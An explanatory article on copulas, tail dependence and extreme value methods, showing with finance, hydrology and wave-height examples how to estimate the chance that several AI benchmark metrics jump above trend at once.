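# Tail dependence, copulas and multivariate extreme value methods for technology and AI progress series

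## What it means for several AI metrics to jump together

The statistics of joint extremes deals with how often several quantities reach unusually high values at the same time. Hydrologists use it to estimate the chance that several rivers flood in the same week, and insurers use it for large losses in many parts of a portfolio at once. In principle, the same methods can estimate how often several measures of artificial intelligence (AI) capability will rise much faster than usual at the same time.

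Most of these metrics come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks that developers and outside testers give each new model. A metric can be the score on one benchmark or an index that combines scores from many.

### A jump in one metric

A progress series is a list of dated values of one metric. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, publishes one for the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which measures model capability on a single scale. In that series, the record-setting reasoning models run from OpenAI's o1-mini, at 136.64 in September 2024, to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, at 162.48 in June 2026. The trend is the smooth path that follows the series' general movement. Epoch estimates that it rises 14 points a year for these reasoning models and 6 points a year for models that answer without extended reasoning.

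Subtract the trend from a value and what remains is the residual. Take an invented metric whose trend starts at 100 and rises one point a month:

| Release | Month | Score | Trend | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 101 | 100 | +1 |
| B | 3 | 102 | 103 | −1 |
| C | 7 | 109 | 107 | +2 |
| D | 10 | 108 | 110 | −2 |
| E | 14 | 120 | 114 | +6 |
| F | 18 | 121 | 118 | +3 |

A jump is a residual above a stated high threshold. Suppose that, over a long run of earlier releases, only 5% of residuals exceeded 5 points. With the threshold at 5 points, only release E's residual is a jump among the six in the table. Release F has the highest score, but the trend accounts for most of it.

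A jump is a residual above a chosen threshold. Statisticians call any observation above such a threshold an exceedance, and they often set the threshold by percentile. A residual at the 95th percentile is higher than 95% of the others, whatever units the metric uses, so a researcher can apply one standard to very different metrics. The choice of percentile is a convention. *Estimating Concurrent Climate Extremes* (2020) cites a study that counted wind and rainfall as extreme only above their local 98th percentile for the season.

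AI Impacts, a research group that looked for abrupt progress in past inventions, uses another measure, which expresses a discontinuity in years. Its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives the example of a metric that stood at 600 units five years ago, had been gaining two units a year, and now reaches 800. The 200-unit gain equals 100 years of progress at the old rate, and five years have passed, so the discontinuity is 95 years. On the invented metric, release E beats the last record, set by release C seven months earlier, by 11 points. That gain equals 11 months of trend, so the discontinuity is four months. Release E's residual puts it six months ahead of trend. The figures differ because release C was already two months ahead.

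AI Impacts reports only discontinuities equal to ten or more years of progress, so a jump at the 95th percentile is a much smaller event. Even the 2007 advance in computer chess that its *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* uses as an illustration was equal to only a little over five years of progress.

Whether a release counts as a jump can depend on which trend line the analyst chooses. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which sets out the method behind the ECI, estimates that the best models gain 0.55 units a year on the paper's original scale, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 0.67. Extended over one year, the two ends of that interval are 0.22 units apart, more than the 0.14 units between OpenAI's o3 and its successor GPT-5, both at their high settings. A release could therefore sit well above one defensible trend line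 and on or below another. AI Impacts handles this by judgement. Its researchers use the word "robust" only for clear departures from an established trend, because a new point that misses the line is unsurprising when the record is sparse or noisy.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that trend extrapolation assumes continuity, so it cannot predict breakthroughs or plateaus. A researcher needs to estimate the probability of such breaks in the trend, including jumps.

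### From one metric to several

The marginal probability of a jump is the chance that one metric jumps, regardless of the others. In the example, it is 5% per release. The joint probability is the chance that every metric in a stated set jumps at the same release or within the same period.

The simplest way to estimate a joint probability is to count. *Modeling Extreme Events* (2024) does this for some groups of sites, dividing the number of periods in which every site exceeded its threshold by the number of periods on record. This works only if the record contains such periods, and according to *Tail-dependence, exceedance sets, and metric embeddings* (2022), they are rare or absent for large sets of variables. AI records are especially short. Epoch's series has 13 record-setting reasoning models, so at 5% per release the expected number of jumps in a single metric is less than one, let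 alone in four at once. The joint probability therefore has to come from the marginal probabilities and an assumption about how the metrics depend on one another.

That assumption matters enormously. Take four metrics that each jump at 5% of releases. If they are independent, so that a jump in one has no bearing on the others, their probabilities multiply:

0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.00000625

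If four metrics each jump at 5 in 100 releases, independently of one another, all four jump together at about 6 releases in a million, or one in 160,000. If the four always jump together, the joint probability is 5 in 100, which is 8,000 times higher. With 50 major releases a year, that means an average of one joint jump every 3,200 years in the first case and five every two years in the second. Each metric's own probability of jumping is the same in both cases, so studying the metrics separately cannot show which case holds.

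The ground between the two figures becomes clearer with the calculation in steps. Start with the 5% chance that the first metric jumps. Multiply by the chance that the second jumps given that the first has, then by the chance that the third jumps given the first two, then by the chance that the fourth jumps given the other three. Under independence each of the later factors is 0.05, and under perfect dependence each is 1. With invented middling values of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 the answer is 0.00525, or about one release in 190, which is 840 times the independent figure. Each of these factors describes what the metrics do when at least one of them is already in its top 5%. Everything between 6 in a million and 5 in 100 therefore turns on dependence in the tail, the region of rare high values. (Metrics that tend to gain at one another's expense could jump together even less often than independent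 ones.)

The same arithmetic applies to floods and droughts. According to *Unravelling compound risks of hydrological extremes in a changing climate* (2024), the probability that independent events occur together is the product of their individual probabilities, but the compound risk can be much higher when climate change links the events.

Dependence makes it more likely that all the metrics jump together, but less likely that at least one jumps. *Modeling extremal dependence in multivariate and spatial problems* (2024) treats both probabilities, which are easy to confuse. If each of four metrics has a 5% chance of jumping at a given release, the chance of at least one jump is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 18.5%, when they are independent, and 5% when they always move together.

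The correlation coefficient, the most familiar summary of dependence, runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two variables follow a straight line. Rank correlation uses only the order of the values, so a few huge ones cannot dominate it. Spearman's version replaces each value with its rank and then computes the ordinary correlation. Kendall's version is the share of release pairs that the two metrics put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. All of these measures average over all releases, most of which are unremarkable, and so lose information about the tail. A copula keeps that information because it holds the full pattern of dependence between the metrics' percentiles.

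### What a broad jump would mean

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in 2026, shows how much one model's results can differ across metrics. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports that it set a record of 170 on Epoch's scale for mathematics but scored 164 on the scale for software engineering, behind the 167 of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. The independent tester Artificial Analysis found nearly the reverse. Its *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the model gained two points over its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on an index of coding agents but tied with it at 61 on a general index of intelligence. These are raw scores, not residuals, so they can't establish whether any metric jumped, but they do show that one metric could jump without another.

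A jump on one benchmark can have many local causes. The developer may have trained the model on similar tasks, or someone may have found a better way to prompt it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of adding large numbers, where performance rose sharply once people prompted models to work step by step, while overall performance kept improving steadily. Simultaneous jumps in mathematics, software engineering and several other fields are hard to explain this way, and a common shock, such as a new training method that raises all the scores at once, is a better explanation.

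A jump across many metrics would leave its cause partly uncertain. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two worlds that produce similar scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so a developer who improves it raises every score. In the "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, but developers pay to improve them all because customers want them all. A joint jump fits the deep world better, though a company with a large enough budget could produce one in the contingent world.

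Breadth also matters for safety policy. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common rule for deciding when AI has begun to speed up AI research itself: quantify progress, establish a baseline trend, then test whether a new model breaks it. If a jump in any one of four unrelated metrics were enough, the test would raise a false alarm at 18.5% of releases when the underlying pace had not changed. Requiring all four to jump would nearly eliminate false alarms, provided the metrics are unrelated. If they overlap heavily, the second, third and fourth jumps add little evidence to the first.

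### Fixing the event before estimating it

We can assign a probability to a joint jump only after specifying its metrics, thresholds and time window. Environmental statisticians do this routinely. In *Exploring climate change effects on concurrent floods and concurrent droughts* (2026), a flood event occurs when the weekly maximum flows of four rivers all exceed their own 10-year levels, the flows that each river exceeds once in ten years on average. *Extreme Dependence Models* (2015) instead uses fixed concentrations of air pollutants. One of its events is sulphur dioxide above 95, nitric oxide above 270 and nitrogen dioxide above 110 at the same time. It estimates that this event will coincide with fine particles above 166 about once in 50 years. Fixed levels would work poorly for AI scores because the trend eventually carries every metric past any fixed level, so the thresholds should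 be set on the residuals from that trend.

A technology can be measured in several ways, and a jump in one metric may barely show in another. AI Impacts' metrics for the cotton gin include cotton ginned per minute in a laboratory, cotton ginned per worker per day and the number of worker injuries. A new machine could greatly increase the first with little effect on the last. For AI benchmarks, even a single metric can change over time. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026), an audit of the records that forecasters use, found that new versions of a benchmark did not always keep the old scale and that testing procedures changed. Epoch AI also refits the ECI to all its data as new results arrive, so a model's value can shift even if the model has not changed. This is probably why GPT-5.6 Sol is at 161.06 in Epoch's trend data and 162 in Lee's comparison. Metrics can also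 overlap. Epoch builds its mathematics and software scales from subsets of the benchmarks in the general index, so a jump in one of those scales and a jump in the general index are partly the same event.

Raising the thresholds makes a joint jump rarer, and how much rarer depends on how strongly the metrics are linked. If four metrics always move together, raising all four thresholds from the 95th to the 98th percentile cuts the joint probability from 5% to 2%. If they are independent, the probability falls from about 6 in a million to 0.16 in a million. The ratio between the two cases therefore grows from 8,000 to 125,000.

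**Time window.** Suppose ten models come out each quarter and jumps are independent from one release to the next. The chance that a given metric jumps at least once in the quarter is then 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Four independent metrics would all jump at least once in about 2.6% of quarters, but the chance that they all jump at the same release during a quarter is only about 6 in 100,000. A quarterly window also counts cases where four developers each make a narrow advance in their own speciality and no single model is broadly ahead of trend.

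## Why ordinary correlation misleads about joint extremes

An analyst with too few joint jumps to count might turn to the correlation between two metrics' residuals, which uses every release on record. But correlation can overstate or understate how often extremes coincide. It also changes with the choice of observations, even when the relationship between the variables stays the same. Most of the evidence comes from finance, where investors who diversify across countries need to know whether the markets will fall together.

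### Selecting large movements changes the correlation

Longin and Solnik (2000), in *Extreme Correlation of International Equity Markets*, suppose that American and British market returns follow a bivariate normal distribution (the two-variable version of the bell curve) with a constant correlation of 0.50. They split the returns into two halves by the size of the American return, ignoring its sign. The correlation is 0.21 in the half with small American returns and 0.62 in the half with large ones. The link between the markets never changes in this example, so someone who saw only these two figures could wrongly conclude that turbulence strengthens it.

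To see why, write the British return, in standard deviations, as

y = ρx + √(1 − ρ²) × v

where x is the American return, ρ is the correlation and v is noise unrelated to x. The noise has the same spread whatever x does. Keeping only the small values of x removes most of the variation that the markets share and leaves the noise untouched, so the correlation drops. Keeping only the large values, positive and negative together, stretches the shared part, and the correlation rises. Boyer, Gibson and Loretan (1997), in *Pitfalls in Tests for Changes in Correlations*, derive the exact size of the effect for normal variables:

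ρ_A = ρ / √(ρ² + (1 − ρ²) × Var(x) / Var(x | A))

Here A is the set of x values that the analyst keeps, Var(x) is the overall variance of x, and Var(x | A) is its variance among the values kept. In the example, Var(x) is 1. The half with small returns has a variance of about 0.143, which gives a correlation of 0.5 / √(0.25 + 0.75/0.143), or 0.21. The other half has a variance of about 1.857, which gives a correlation of 0.62.

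Both correlations rise when only the most extreme values count as large. With ρ still at 0.50, the correlation is 0.77 among the most extreme 10% of x values (5% at each end) and 0.42 among the other 90%. Boyer and colleagues then applied the same split to daily changes in the German mark and the Japanese yen against the dollar from 1991 to 1998, which had an overall correlation of 0.504. They found correlations of 0.73 among the extreme 10% and 0.39 among the rest. Both figures lie within the range from their simulations of normal data with a constant correlation, so the gap isn't evidence that the two currencies became more closely linked on days with large changes.

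This effect can overturn a substantive finding. Forbes and Rigobon (1999), in *No Contagion, Only Interdependence*, studied the Hong Kong stock market crash of October 1997, after which prices fell around the world. Economists speak of contagion when the link between markets strengthens after a shock. In the month from 17 October, Hong Kong's correlation with 27 other markets averaged 0.53, up from 0.20 over the preceding 21 months, and a standard test found a significant increase for 15 of them. But Hong Kong's returns were also far more volatile in that month, which raises the correlation by itself. Forbes and Rigobon removed this effect with the formula

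ρ = ρ* / √(1 + δ(1 − ρ*²))

where ρ* is the measured correlation and δ is the proportional increase in the variance of Hong Kong's returns (1 if it doubles). The average for the month of turmoil fell to 0.32, and only Italy's increase remained significant.

That is weaker evidence against contagion than the paper's title suggests. A single month supplies few observations, and the test could not distinguish France's result from chance even though its corrected correlation more than doubled, from 0.25 to 0.60. The correction also assumes that no unobserved shock hits both markets and that influence runs only outwards from Hong Kong. A study of joint AI jumps has to look for shocks that hit several series at once, so an analyst can't simply apply the formula to AI series.

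The same problem arises with AI benchmarks. Suppose an analyst selects the model releases that landed far from trend, in either direction, on one benchmark. Residuals on that benchmark and a second one will probably correlate more strongly among these releases than among the rest, even if the two benchmarks are no more closely linked there. A jump, however, is a departure in one direction only, and if the residuals are normal, selecting only jumps weakens the correlation instead.

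### Requiring both variables to be high lowers it

The exceedance correlation is the correlation between two variables computed only from observations where both exceed a high threshold. For two normal variables with a correlation of 0.80, Longin and Solnik put it at 0.48 when the threshold is one standard deviation above the mean, and at 0.36, 0.24 and 0.14 for two, three and four. It approaches zero as the threshold rises, as it does for any normal pair with a correlation below 1.

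Exceedance correlation measures how closely the extreme values move together, which differs slightly from how often they coincide. The table therefore also gives the probability that the second variable exceeds the threshold given that the first does, calculated from the same normal distribution.

| Standard deviations above the mean | Exceedance correlation | Chance that the second exceeds, given the first | Same chance under independence |
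|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.48 | 62% | 16% |
| 2 | 0.36 | 43% | 2.3% |
| 3 | 0.24 | 28% | 0.13% |
| 4 | 0.14 | 16% | 0.003% |

When two jointly normal variables have a correlation of 0.80 and one is at least four standard deviations above its mean, the other falls short of that level about five times in six. The full-sample correlation suggests that the two nearly always move together, which overstates how often their extremes coincide. Treating the extremes as independent because they become so in the limit would be a worse mistake, since at four standard deviations they still coincide about 5,000 times as often as they would under independence. Malevergne and Sornette likewise warn in *Investigating Extreme Dependences* that conditional correlations fade so slowly that they may remain significant in most practical applications.

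When two normal variables are positively correlated and the analyst keeps only observations where one of them exceeds a threshold, the ​correlation in the remaining data depends on whether the threshold applies to signed or absolute values. As the threshold rises, the correlation approaches 0 if the analyst selects on signed values and 1 if the analyst selects on absolute values. Signed values above a high threshold bunch just beyond it because much larger ones are so rare. They therefore vary very little, and most of the remaining variation in the other variable is noise. Selecting on absolute values instead keeps two distant clusters, one in each tail, so the correlation is high even if the second variable merely tends to have the same sign as the first.

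Malevergne and Sornette compared six measures of extreme dependence and concluded that none is sufficient on its own. In some of their examples, the conditional correlation vanishes in the limit while λ, the limiting chance that one variable is extreme given that the other is, stays above zero. In others, λ is zero but the conditional correlation does not vanish.

### Crashes and booms in five stock markets

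To test a claim that markets correlate more strongly in extreme months, we therefore need to know how strongly normal variables with the same overall correlation would correlate at the same threshold. Longin and Solnik made that comparison for the US stock market paired with each of the UK, French, German and Japanese markets, using 456 monthly returns from January 1959 to December 1996.

For each pair, they fitted one curve to each market's returns beyond the threshold and a single parameter to the link between the two tails. They converted that parameter into a correlation, which is 0 when the extremes are independent and 1 when they are totally dependent. The exact size of a return short of the threshold doesn't affect the estimate, only the fact that it fell short. The results for the United States and the United Kingdom, which had an ordinary correlation of 0.519, were as follows.

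| Threshold, in percentage points from the mean return | Correlation of falls | Correlation of rises | Normal benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.530 | 0.415 | 0.51 |
| 3 | 0.579 | 0.353 | 0.44 |
| 5 | 0.553 | 0.360 | 0.39 |
| 8 | 0.600 | 0.293 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 0.676 | 0.189 | 0.21 |

The correlation among rises shrinks at higher thresholds, roughly as it would for normal variables, but the correlation among falls grows. At a threshold five points below the mean, it is 0.55 against a benchmark of 0.39. If returns were normal, a gap that large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. Longin and Solnik rejected normality for large falls in all four pairs but could not reject it for large rises.

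A low threshold biases the estimate by including ordinary months, while a high one leaves few observations. Longin and Solnik used simulations to find the best compromise, which for the United States left 25 falls of more than 6.12% and 18 rises of more than 7.21%. At thresholds chosen this way, the correlation averaged 0.505 for falls and 0.124 for rises across the four pairs. The difference was statistically significant for the pairs with the United Kingdom, France and Germany, but not for the one with Japan. The October 1987 crash does not account for the result, since the British market alone had 29 months with returns below −8%.

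The finding about crashes is much firmer than the finding about booms. Tests rejected normality for crashes but only failed to reject it for booms, where there were a few dozen observations at most. For the United States and the United Kingdom, the correlation of large rises was 0.226 with a standard error of 0.120, which is compatible with almost no dependence between booms and also with a correlation above 0.4.

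Even so, the asymmetry shows that dependence in one tail is a poor guide to dependence in the other. A bivariate normal model cannot reproduce it because it treats both tails alike. Capability jumps belong to the upper tail, so the tendency of markets to move together in a crisis gives no reason to expect AI metrics to surge together. A high correlation between two benchmarks might even come mostly from the lower tail. If the record includes small, cheap models that score below trend on both, those releases raise the correlation without providing evidence about joint jumps.

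### What a correlation leaves open

For jointly normal variables, the correlation and the two marginal distributions determine the joint distribution. The same is true within any one type of elliptical distribution, a wider family whose contours of equal probability density are ellipses. *Correlation and Dependence in Risk Management* (Embrechts, McNeil and Straumann, first circulated in 1998) lists the fallacies that arise when people apply reasoning from this family to other variables. The most important is the belief that marginal distributions and a correlation determine the joint distribution.

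A small construction shows how badly this can go wrong. Here are three ways to build a pair of variables, x and y, that each follow the standard bell curve and have a correlation of 0.50:

- **Normal pair.** The two follow a bivariate normal distribution.
- **Copying pair.** On a coin toss, y either copies x exactly or takes an independent value.
- **Flipping pair.** y equals x as long as x is within 2.03 standard deviations of zero, and equals −x beyond that.

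The chance that y exceeds a high percentile, given that x exceeds the same one, differs greatly between them:

| Pair | 95th percentile | 98th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 24% | 17% |
| Copying | 53% | 51% |
| Flipping | 57% | 0% |

An analyst who knew both marginal distributions and the correlation exactly could not choose between these rows. Spearman's rank correlation barely helps, since it is 0.48 for the normal pair and 0.50 for the copying pair. Joint exceedances at a lower threshold don't always predict those at a higher one either. The flipping pair has the most at the 95th percentile and none at the 98th. A flipping pair is very unlikely in practice, but two metrics could behave somewhat like the copying pair if a shared advance sometimes drove both and they moved separately at other times.

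Embrechts, McNeil and Straumann also reject the belief that, whatever the marginal distributions, a suitable joint distribution can give any correlation between −1 and 1. Let the logarithm of x follow the standard bell curve, and let y be the cube of x. Each variable then determines the other completely, and every extreme of x coincides with an extreme of y. Their correlation is only 0.16, because a handful of enormous values of y dominate the calculation and a straight line fits them poorly. No other arrangement of the same two marginal distributions gives a higher figure. If one metric has a few huge residuals, a correlation near zero may therefore conceal jumps that always coincide. (Rank correlation does solve this problem, since it equals 1 here.)

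Weaker correlation between the parts of a portfolio can also raise the loss that the portfolio has only a small chance, say 5%, of exceeding. Risk managers often assume that this loss is largest when the parts are as correlated as possible. Suppose that two loans each have a 4% chance of losing 100. If they always default together, the chance of any loss is 4%, so the smallest loss that the portfolio has at most a 5% chance of exceeding is zero. If they default independently, the chance of at least one default is 7.84%, and that threshold rises to 100. Weaker dependence makes a double loss less likely but at least one loss more likely, and the same is true of joint and single jumps.

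Dependence can even lie entirely in the tails or entirely outside them. *Assessing extremal dependence of North Sea storm severity* (Kereszturi, Tawn and Jonathan, 2016) mentions two standard kinds of time series model. In a Gaussian autoregressive model, each value is correlated with the one before, but the tendency of extremes to follow one another falls towards zero as the threshold for an extreme rises. In the ARCH models that economists use for volatile markets, successive values are uncorrelated but extremes still cluster.

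### Wave heights in the North Sea

Assuming that extremes always coincide more than correlation suggests, as they did in the stock market crashes, would probably overstate the risk in the main case Kereszturi and colleagues study. Companies with several offshore structures need to know how likely one storm is to bring extreme waves to more than one of them. Most available models for extremes across many sites assume asymptotic dependence, which means that, given an extreme at one site, the chance of an equally rare extreme at another stays above zero however high the threshold. Under asymptotic independence, that chance shrinks towards zero, as it does for normal variables.

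Kereszturi and colleagues used a computer reconstruction of sea conditions at 150 North Sea locations from September 1957 to December 2012, which gave them about 58,000 values of wave height over three-hour periods and 916 separate storm peaks. For pairs of locations, they estimated how strongly the extremes depended on each other and compared this with the pair's rank correlation. They repeated the comparison on simulated samples of the same size from models with known tail behaviour. In the larger sample, the reconstructed waves resembled the asymptotically independent models. Locations along some lines matched the normal model, while those along lines from north-west to south-east matched a different asymptotically independent model.

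In their design example, the storm-peak wave height that occurs on average once in 100 years is about 15.5 metres at a typical location. A storm brings waves of this height to one site, and a second site lies about 2.6 degrees away, with a correlation of 0.8 between the two. The median height at the second site is also about 15.5 metres under strong asymptotic dependence, but about 13.5 metres under the normal model. An engineer who wrongly assumed asymptotic dependence would pay for more strength than the structure needs, and with a limited budget might leave other risks uncovered.

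The overstatement grows without limit as the threshold rises. If two sites were independent but the engineer assumed a 50% chance that an extreme at one would accompany an extreme at the other, the estimated joint probability would be 50 times too high at the 99th percentile and 500 times too high at the 99.9th. Conversely, assuming asymptotic independence where the extremes do coincide understates the risk.

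Data often cannot rule out either mistake. The 916 storm peaks were consistent with the normal model, but the uncertainty ranges of the rival models overlapped heavily. That sample was too small to show which class was right, even though it was about 70 times the size of Epoch's record-setting series of 13 AI models. When Kereszturi and colleagues simulated samples of 916 from normal pairs with a rank correlation above 0.6, the range of estimates included the value that marks asymptotic dependence, so an analyst could easily have picked the wrong class.

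## Copulas and the tail behaviour each family assumes

A copula contains the information about dependence that a correlation leaves out. Choosing one is hard because copulas that give similar probabilities for ordinary releases can give very different probabilities for joint jumps.

### Sklar's theorem

The mathematician Abe Sklar showed in 1959 that any joint distribution separates into its marginal distributions and a copula. For two metrics the theorem reads

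F(x, y) = C(G(x), H(y))

G(x) is the probability that the first metric's residual is no higher than x, and H(y) is the probability that the second metric's residual is no higher than y. F(x, y) is the probability that both are true at the same release. The copula C takes two percentiles, written as numbers from 0 to 1, and returns that joint probability.

Suppose each metric jumps when it passes its own 95th percentile. The chance that neither jumps is C(0.95, 0.95). If the metrics are independent, the copula multiplies its two inputs and gives 0.9025. If they always reach the same percentile together, it gives 0.95. The chance that both jump is 1 − 0.95 − 0.95 + C(0.95, 0.95), which is 0.25% in the first case and 5% in the second.

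The theorem also works in reverse, in that any copula combined with any marginal distributions produces a valid joint distribution (Donnelly and Embrechts, 2010, *The Devil is in the Tails*). An analyst can therefore hold the marginal distributions fixed, swap one copula for another and see how much the answer changes. The copula of a joint distribution is unique only if the marginal distributions are continuous. A benchmark of 30 questions has only 31 possible scores, so ties are common and more than one copula can describe the same results.

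Stretching or squeezing a variable's scale leaves the copula unchanged as long as the order of the values stays the same. Taking the cube of every residual, for instance, makes no difference. (Transforming the raw scores before removing the trend can make a difference, because it can change which residuals are largest.)

To estimate a copula, the analyst first replaces each residual with its percentile, usually by ranking the residuals from lowest to highest and dividing each rank by the number of releases plus one. This keeps every percentile strictly between 0 and 1. The table shows this calculation for the six releases of the invented metric from the first section and for a second invented metric on a different scale.

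| Release | First residual | Percentile | Second residual | Percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | 0.43 | −0.8 | 0.14 |
| B | −1 | 0.29 | +0.2 | 0.57 |
| C | +2 | 0.57 | +0.4 | 0.71 |
| D | −2 | 0.14 | −0.1 | 0.43 |
| E | +6 | 0.86 | +0.9 | 0.86 |
| F | +3 | 0.71 | −0.3 | 0.29 |

Of the 15 pairs of releases, 10 are in the same order on both metrics and 5 are in opposite orders, so Kendall's rank correlation, τ, is (10 − 5)/15, or 1/3. Release E ranks first on both metrics, but the highest percentile that six releases can produce is the 86th. These ranks don't show how the metrics behave above the 95th percentile, so any statement about that region has to come from the choice of copula.

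### Reading λ from the copula

The tail dependence coefficient λ depends only on the copula, and in fact only on its diagonal, where both percentiles are equal. C(t, t) is the probability that both variables are at or below percentile t, and 1 − 2t + C(t, t) is the probability that both are above it. Frahm, Junker and Schmidt (2005), in *Estimating the tail-dependence coefficient*, give the two versions of the coefficient as limits:

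upper λ = limit of (1 − 2t + C(t, t)) / (1 − t) as t rises to 1

lower λ = limit of C(t, t) / t as t falls to 0

Upper λ is the limiting chance that one metric is extremely high given that the other is. Lower λ is the equivalent for extremely low values. Only upper λ concerns jumps. Reversing a copula, or replacing each percentile u with 1 − u, swaps upper and lower λ.

For independent variables, the chance that both exceed percentile t is (1 − t)², so upper λ is the limit of 1 − t as t approaches 1, which is zero. But λ can also be zero for dependent variables, such as the jointly normal ones in the previous section. When λ is zero, a separate coefficient, η, describes how quickly joint extremes become rarer as t rises.

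### Five families

The Gaussian copula is the dependence inside a bivariate normal distribution. It converts each percentile to the matching value on the standard bell curve and then finds the joint probability from a bivariate normal distribution with correlation ρ:

C(u, v) = Φ₂(Φ⁻¹(u), Φ⁻¹(v); ρ)

Φ⁻¹ turns a percentile into a normal value, and Φ₂ is the joint normal distribution. Both versions of λ are zero for every ρ below 1.

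The Student t copula comes from a similar construction. Draw a pair of correlated normal values, then divide both by the same random number. (That number is the square root of a chi-squared variable divided by its degrees of freedom, ν.) When the shared divisor happens to be small, both values become large at once, and this ties the extremes together. With t̄ as the upper-tail probability of the one-variable t distribution with ν + 1 degrees of freedom, λ in each tail is

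λ = 2 t̄(√(ν + 1) × √((1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ)))

The t copula has stronger tail dependence when its degrees of freedom, ν, are lower, and it approaches the Gaussian copula as ν grows. Even at ρ = 0, a t copula with 4 degrees of freedom has a tail dependence coefficient, λ, of about 0.08. Its upper and lower tail dependence are always equal, so an analyst who uses it for AI metrics assumes that joint slumps are as common as joint jumps.

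The Gumbel copula binds only the upper tail. Its formula is

C(u, v) = exp(−[(−ln u)^θ + (−ln v)^θ]^(1/θ))

where θ is at least 1, and θ = 1 gives independence. On the diagonal this simplifies to C(t, t) = t^k, with k = 2^(1/θ). Upper λ is then the limit of 2 − (1 − t^k)/(1 − t). Close to t = 1, the fraction approaches k, which leaves λ = 2 − 2^(1/θ).

Low values coincide under the Clayton copula:

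C(u, v) = (u^(−θ) + v^(−θ) − 1)^(−1/θ)

For positive θ, the Clayton copula's lower λ is 2^(−1/θ) and its upper λ is zero. A study of joint jumps would use the reversed form, which swaps these values so that extreme highs tend to occur together. Gumbel, Clayton and Frank copulas are all Archimedean, meaning that the joint probability is computed from a single function applied to each percentile. Frahm and colleagues cite a proof that, for a broad group of Archimedean copulas with lower tail dependence, the pattern among very small values approaches a Clayton copula. The same result holds for very large values when the copulas are reversed, which is a theoretical reason to consider the reversed Clayton.

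The Frank copula binds neither tail:

C(u, v) = −(1/θ) × ln(1 + (e^(−θu) − 1)(e^(−θv) − 1) / (e^(−θ) − 1))

This copula's dependence is mostly in the middle of the distribution, and its tail dependence coefficient λ is zero at both ends. It suits two metrics that usually rise and fall together but whose extreme values have mostly separate causes.

### The same rank correlation with different tails

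Each family can reproduce the τ of 1/3 from the six releases above. The Gaussian and t copulas do so with ρ = sin(πτ/2) = 0.5, the Gumbel copula with θ = 1/(1 − τ) = 1.5, and the Clayton copula with θ = 2τ/(1 − τ) = 1. The Frank copula has no such simple conversion, but a θ of about 3.31 gives the same τ. The table shows the chance that the second metric exceeds a percentile given that the first does.

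| Copula | Median | 95th percentile | 99th percentile | Upper λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clayton | 67% | 10% | 2% | 0 |
| Frank | 69% | 15% | 3% | 0 |
| Gaussian | 67% | 24% | 13% | 0 |
| Student t, 4 degrees of freedom | 67% | 34% | 29% | 0.25 |
| Gumbel | 67% | 44% | 42% | 0.41 |
| Reversed Clayton | 67% | 51% | 50% | 0.50 |

The choice of copula family matters more as the definition of a jump becomes stricter. The six copulas are hard to tell apart using only whether each residual is above or below its median. At the 95th percentile, a joint jump is about twice as likely under the reversed Clayton copula as under the Gaussian, and 3.5 times as likely as under the Frank. At the 99th percentile, those ratios are about 4 and 15.

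λ alone would hide an important difference between the Gaussian and Frank copulas, since it is zero for both. At the 99th percentile, joint exceedances are 13 times as common under the Gaussian copula as under independence, and at the 99.9th they are 54 times as common. The ratio keeps growing. Under the Frank copula with this τ, it never exceeds about 3.4. For a jump at a stated finite threshold, the chance at that threshold is more useful than the limit.

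Even 100 releases would seldom be enough to tell which copula is right. The expected number of joint jumps at the 95th percentile is 0.7 under the Frank copula, 1.2 under the Gaussian and 2.6 under the reversed Clayton, so a record with two joint jumps would not be unusual under any of them.

Donnelly and Embrechts show the same thing with simulated data. They drew 5,000 points from a Gaussian copula and 5,000 from a Gumbel copula, both with normal marginal distributions and a correlation of about 0.7. Both variables were more than two standard deviations above the mean at 43 points in the Gaussian sample and 70 in the Gumbel sample. Beyond three standard deviations, the counts were 1 and 5. The ratio is larger at three standard deviations than at two, but it rests on only six points.

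### When the thresholds differ

The usual λ uses the same percentile threshold for both metrics, so it can miss part of their dependence. If one metric tends to reach its top 0.7% when the other reaches only its top 1.4%, a measure that counts only cases where both are in their top 1% would understate how closely their extremes are linked.

Furman, Su and Zitikis (2014), in *Paths and indices of maximal tail dependence*, proposed searching over pairs of thresholds. Among all pairs that would give independent variables the same joint probability, their method picks the one with the highest joint probability under the given copula. In one example they varied a parameter of the Marshall-Olkin copula, which describes variables exposed to common shocks. The total loss that a two-part portfolio had a 1% chance of exceeding rose slightly, from 3.36 to 3.46. The standard index of tail dependence,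 where a lower number means stronger dependence, stayed at 1.647 and so did not reflect this increase in risk. The index along the path of pairs their method picks fell from 1.647 to 1.520.

Finding the best path was often difficult, and for some copulas none exists. *Tail copula representation of path-based maximal tail dependence* (Koike, Hofert and Tsunekawa, 2026) removed much of this difficulty by using the tail copula, Λ(x, y). This is the limit of P/t as t shrinks to zero, where P is the probability that one variable is in its most extreme fraction tx and the other is in its most extreme fraction ty. The ordinary λ is Λ(1, 1). The paper proves that, whenever Λ is not zero everywhere, a best path exists and the maximal coefficient is the highest value of Λ(b, 1/b) over all positive b, so the analyst has to search over only one number.

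One of their examples is a Marshall-Olkin copula with parameters 0.35 and 0.7. Its ordinary upper-tail λ is 0.35, but the coefficient is largest at b = √2, where it is about 0.49. Jumps in the two metrics would both be in their top 1% at about 0.36% of releases, while the first metric's jump would be in its top 1.4% and the second's in its top 0.7% at about 0.50% of releases.

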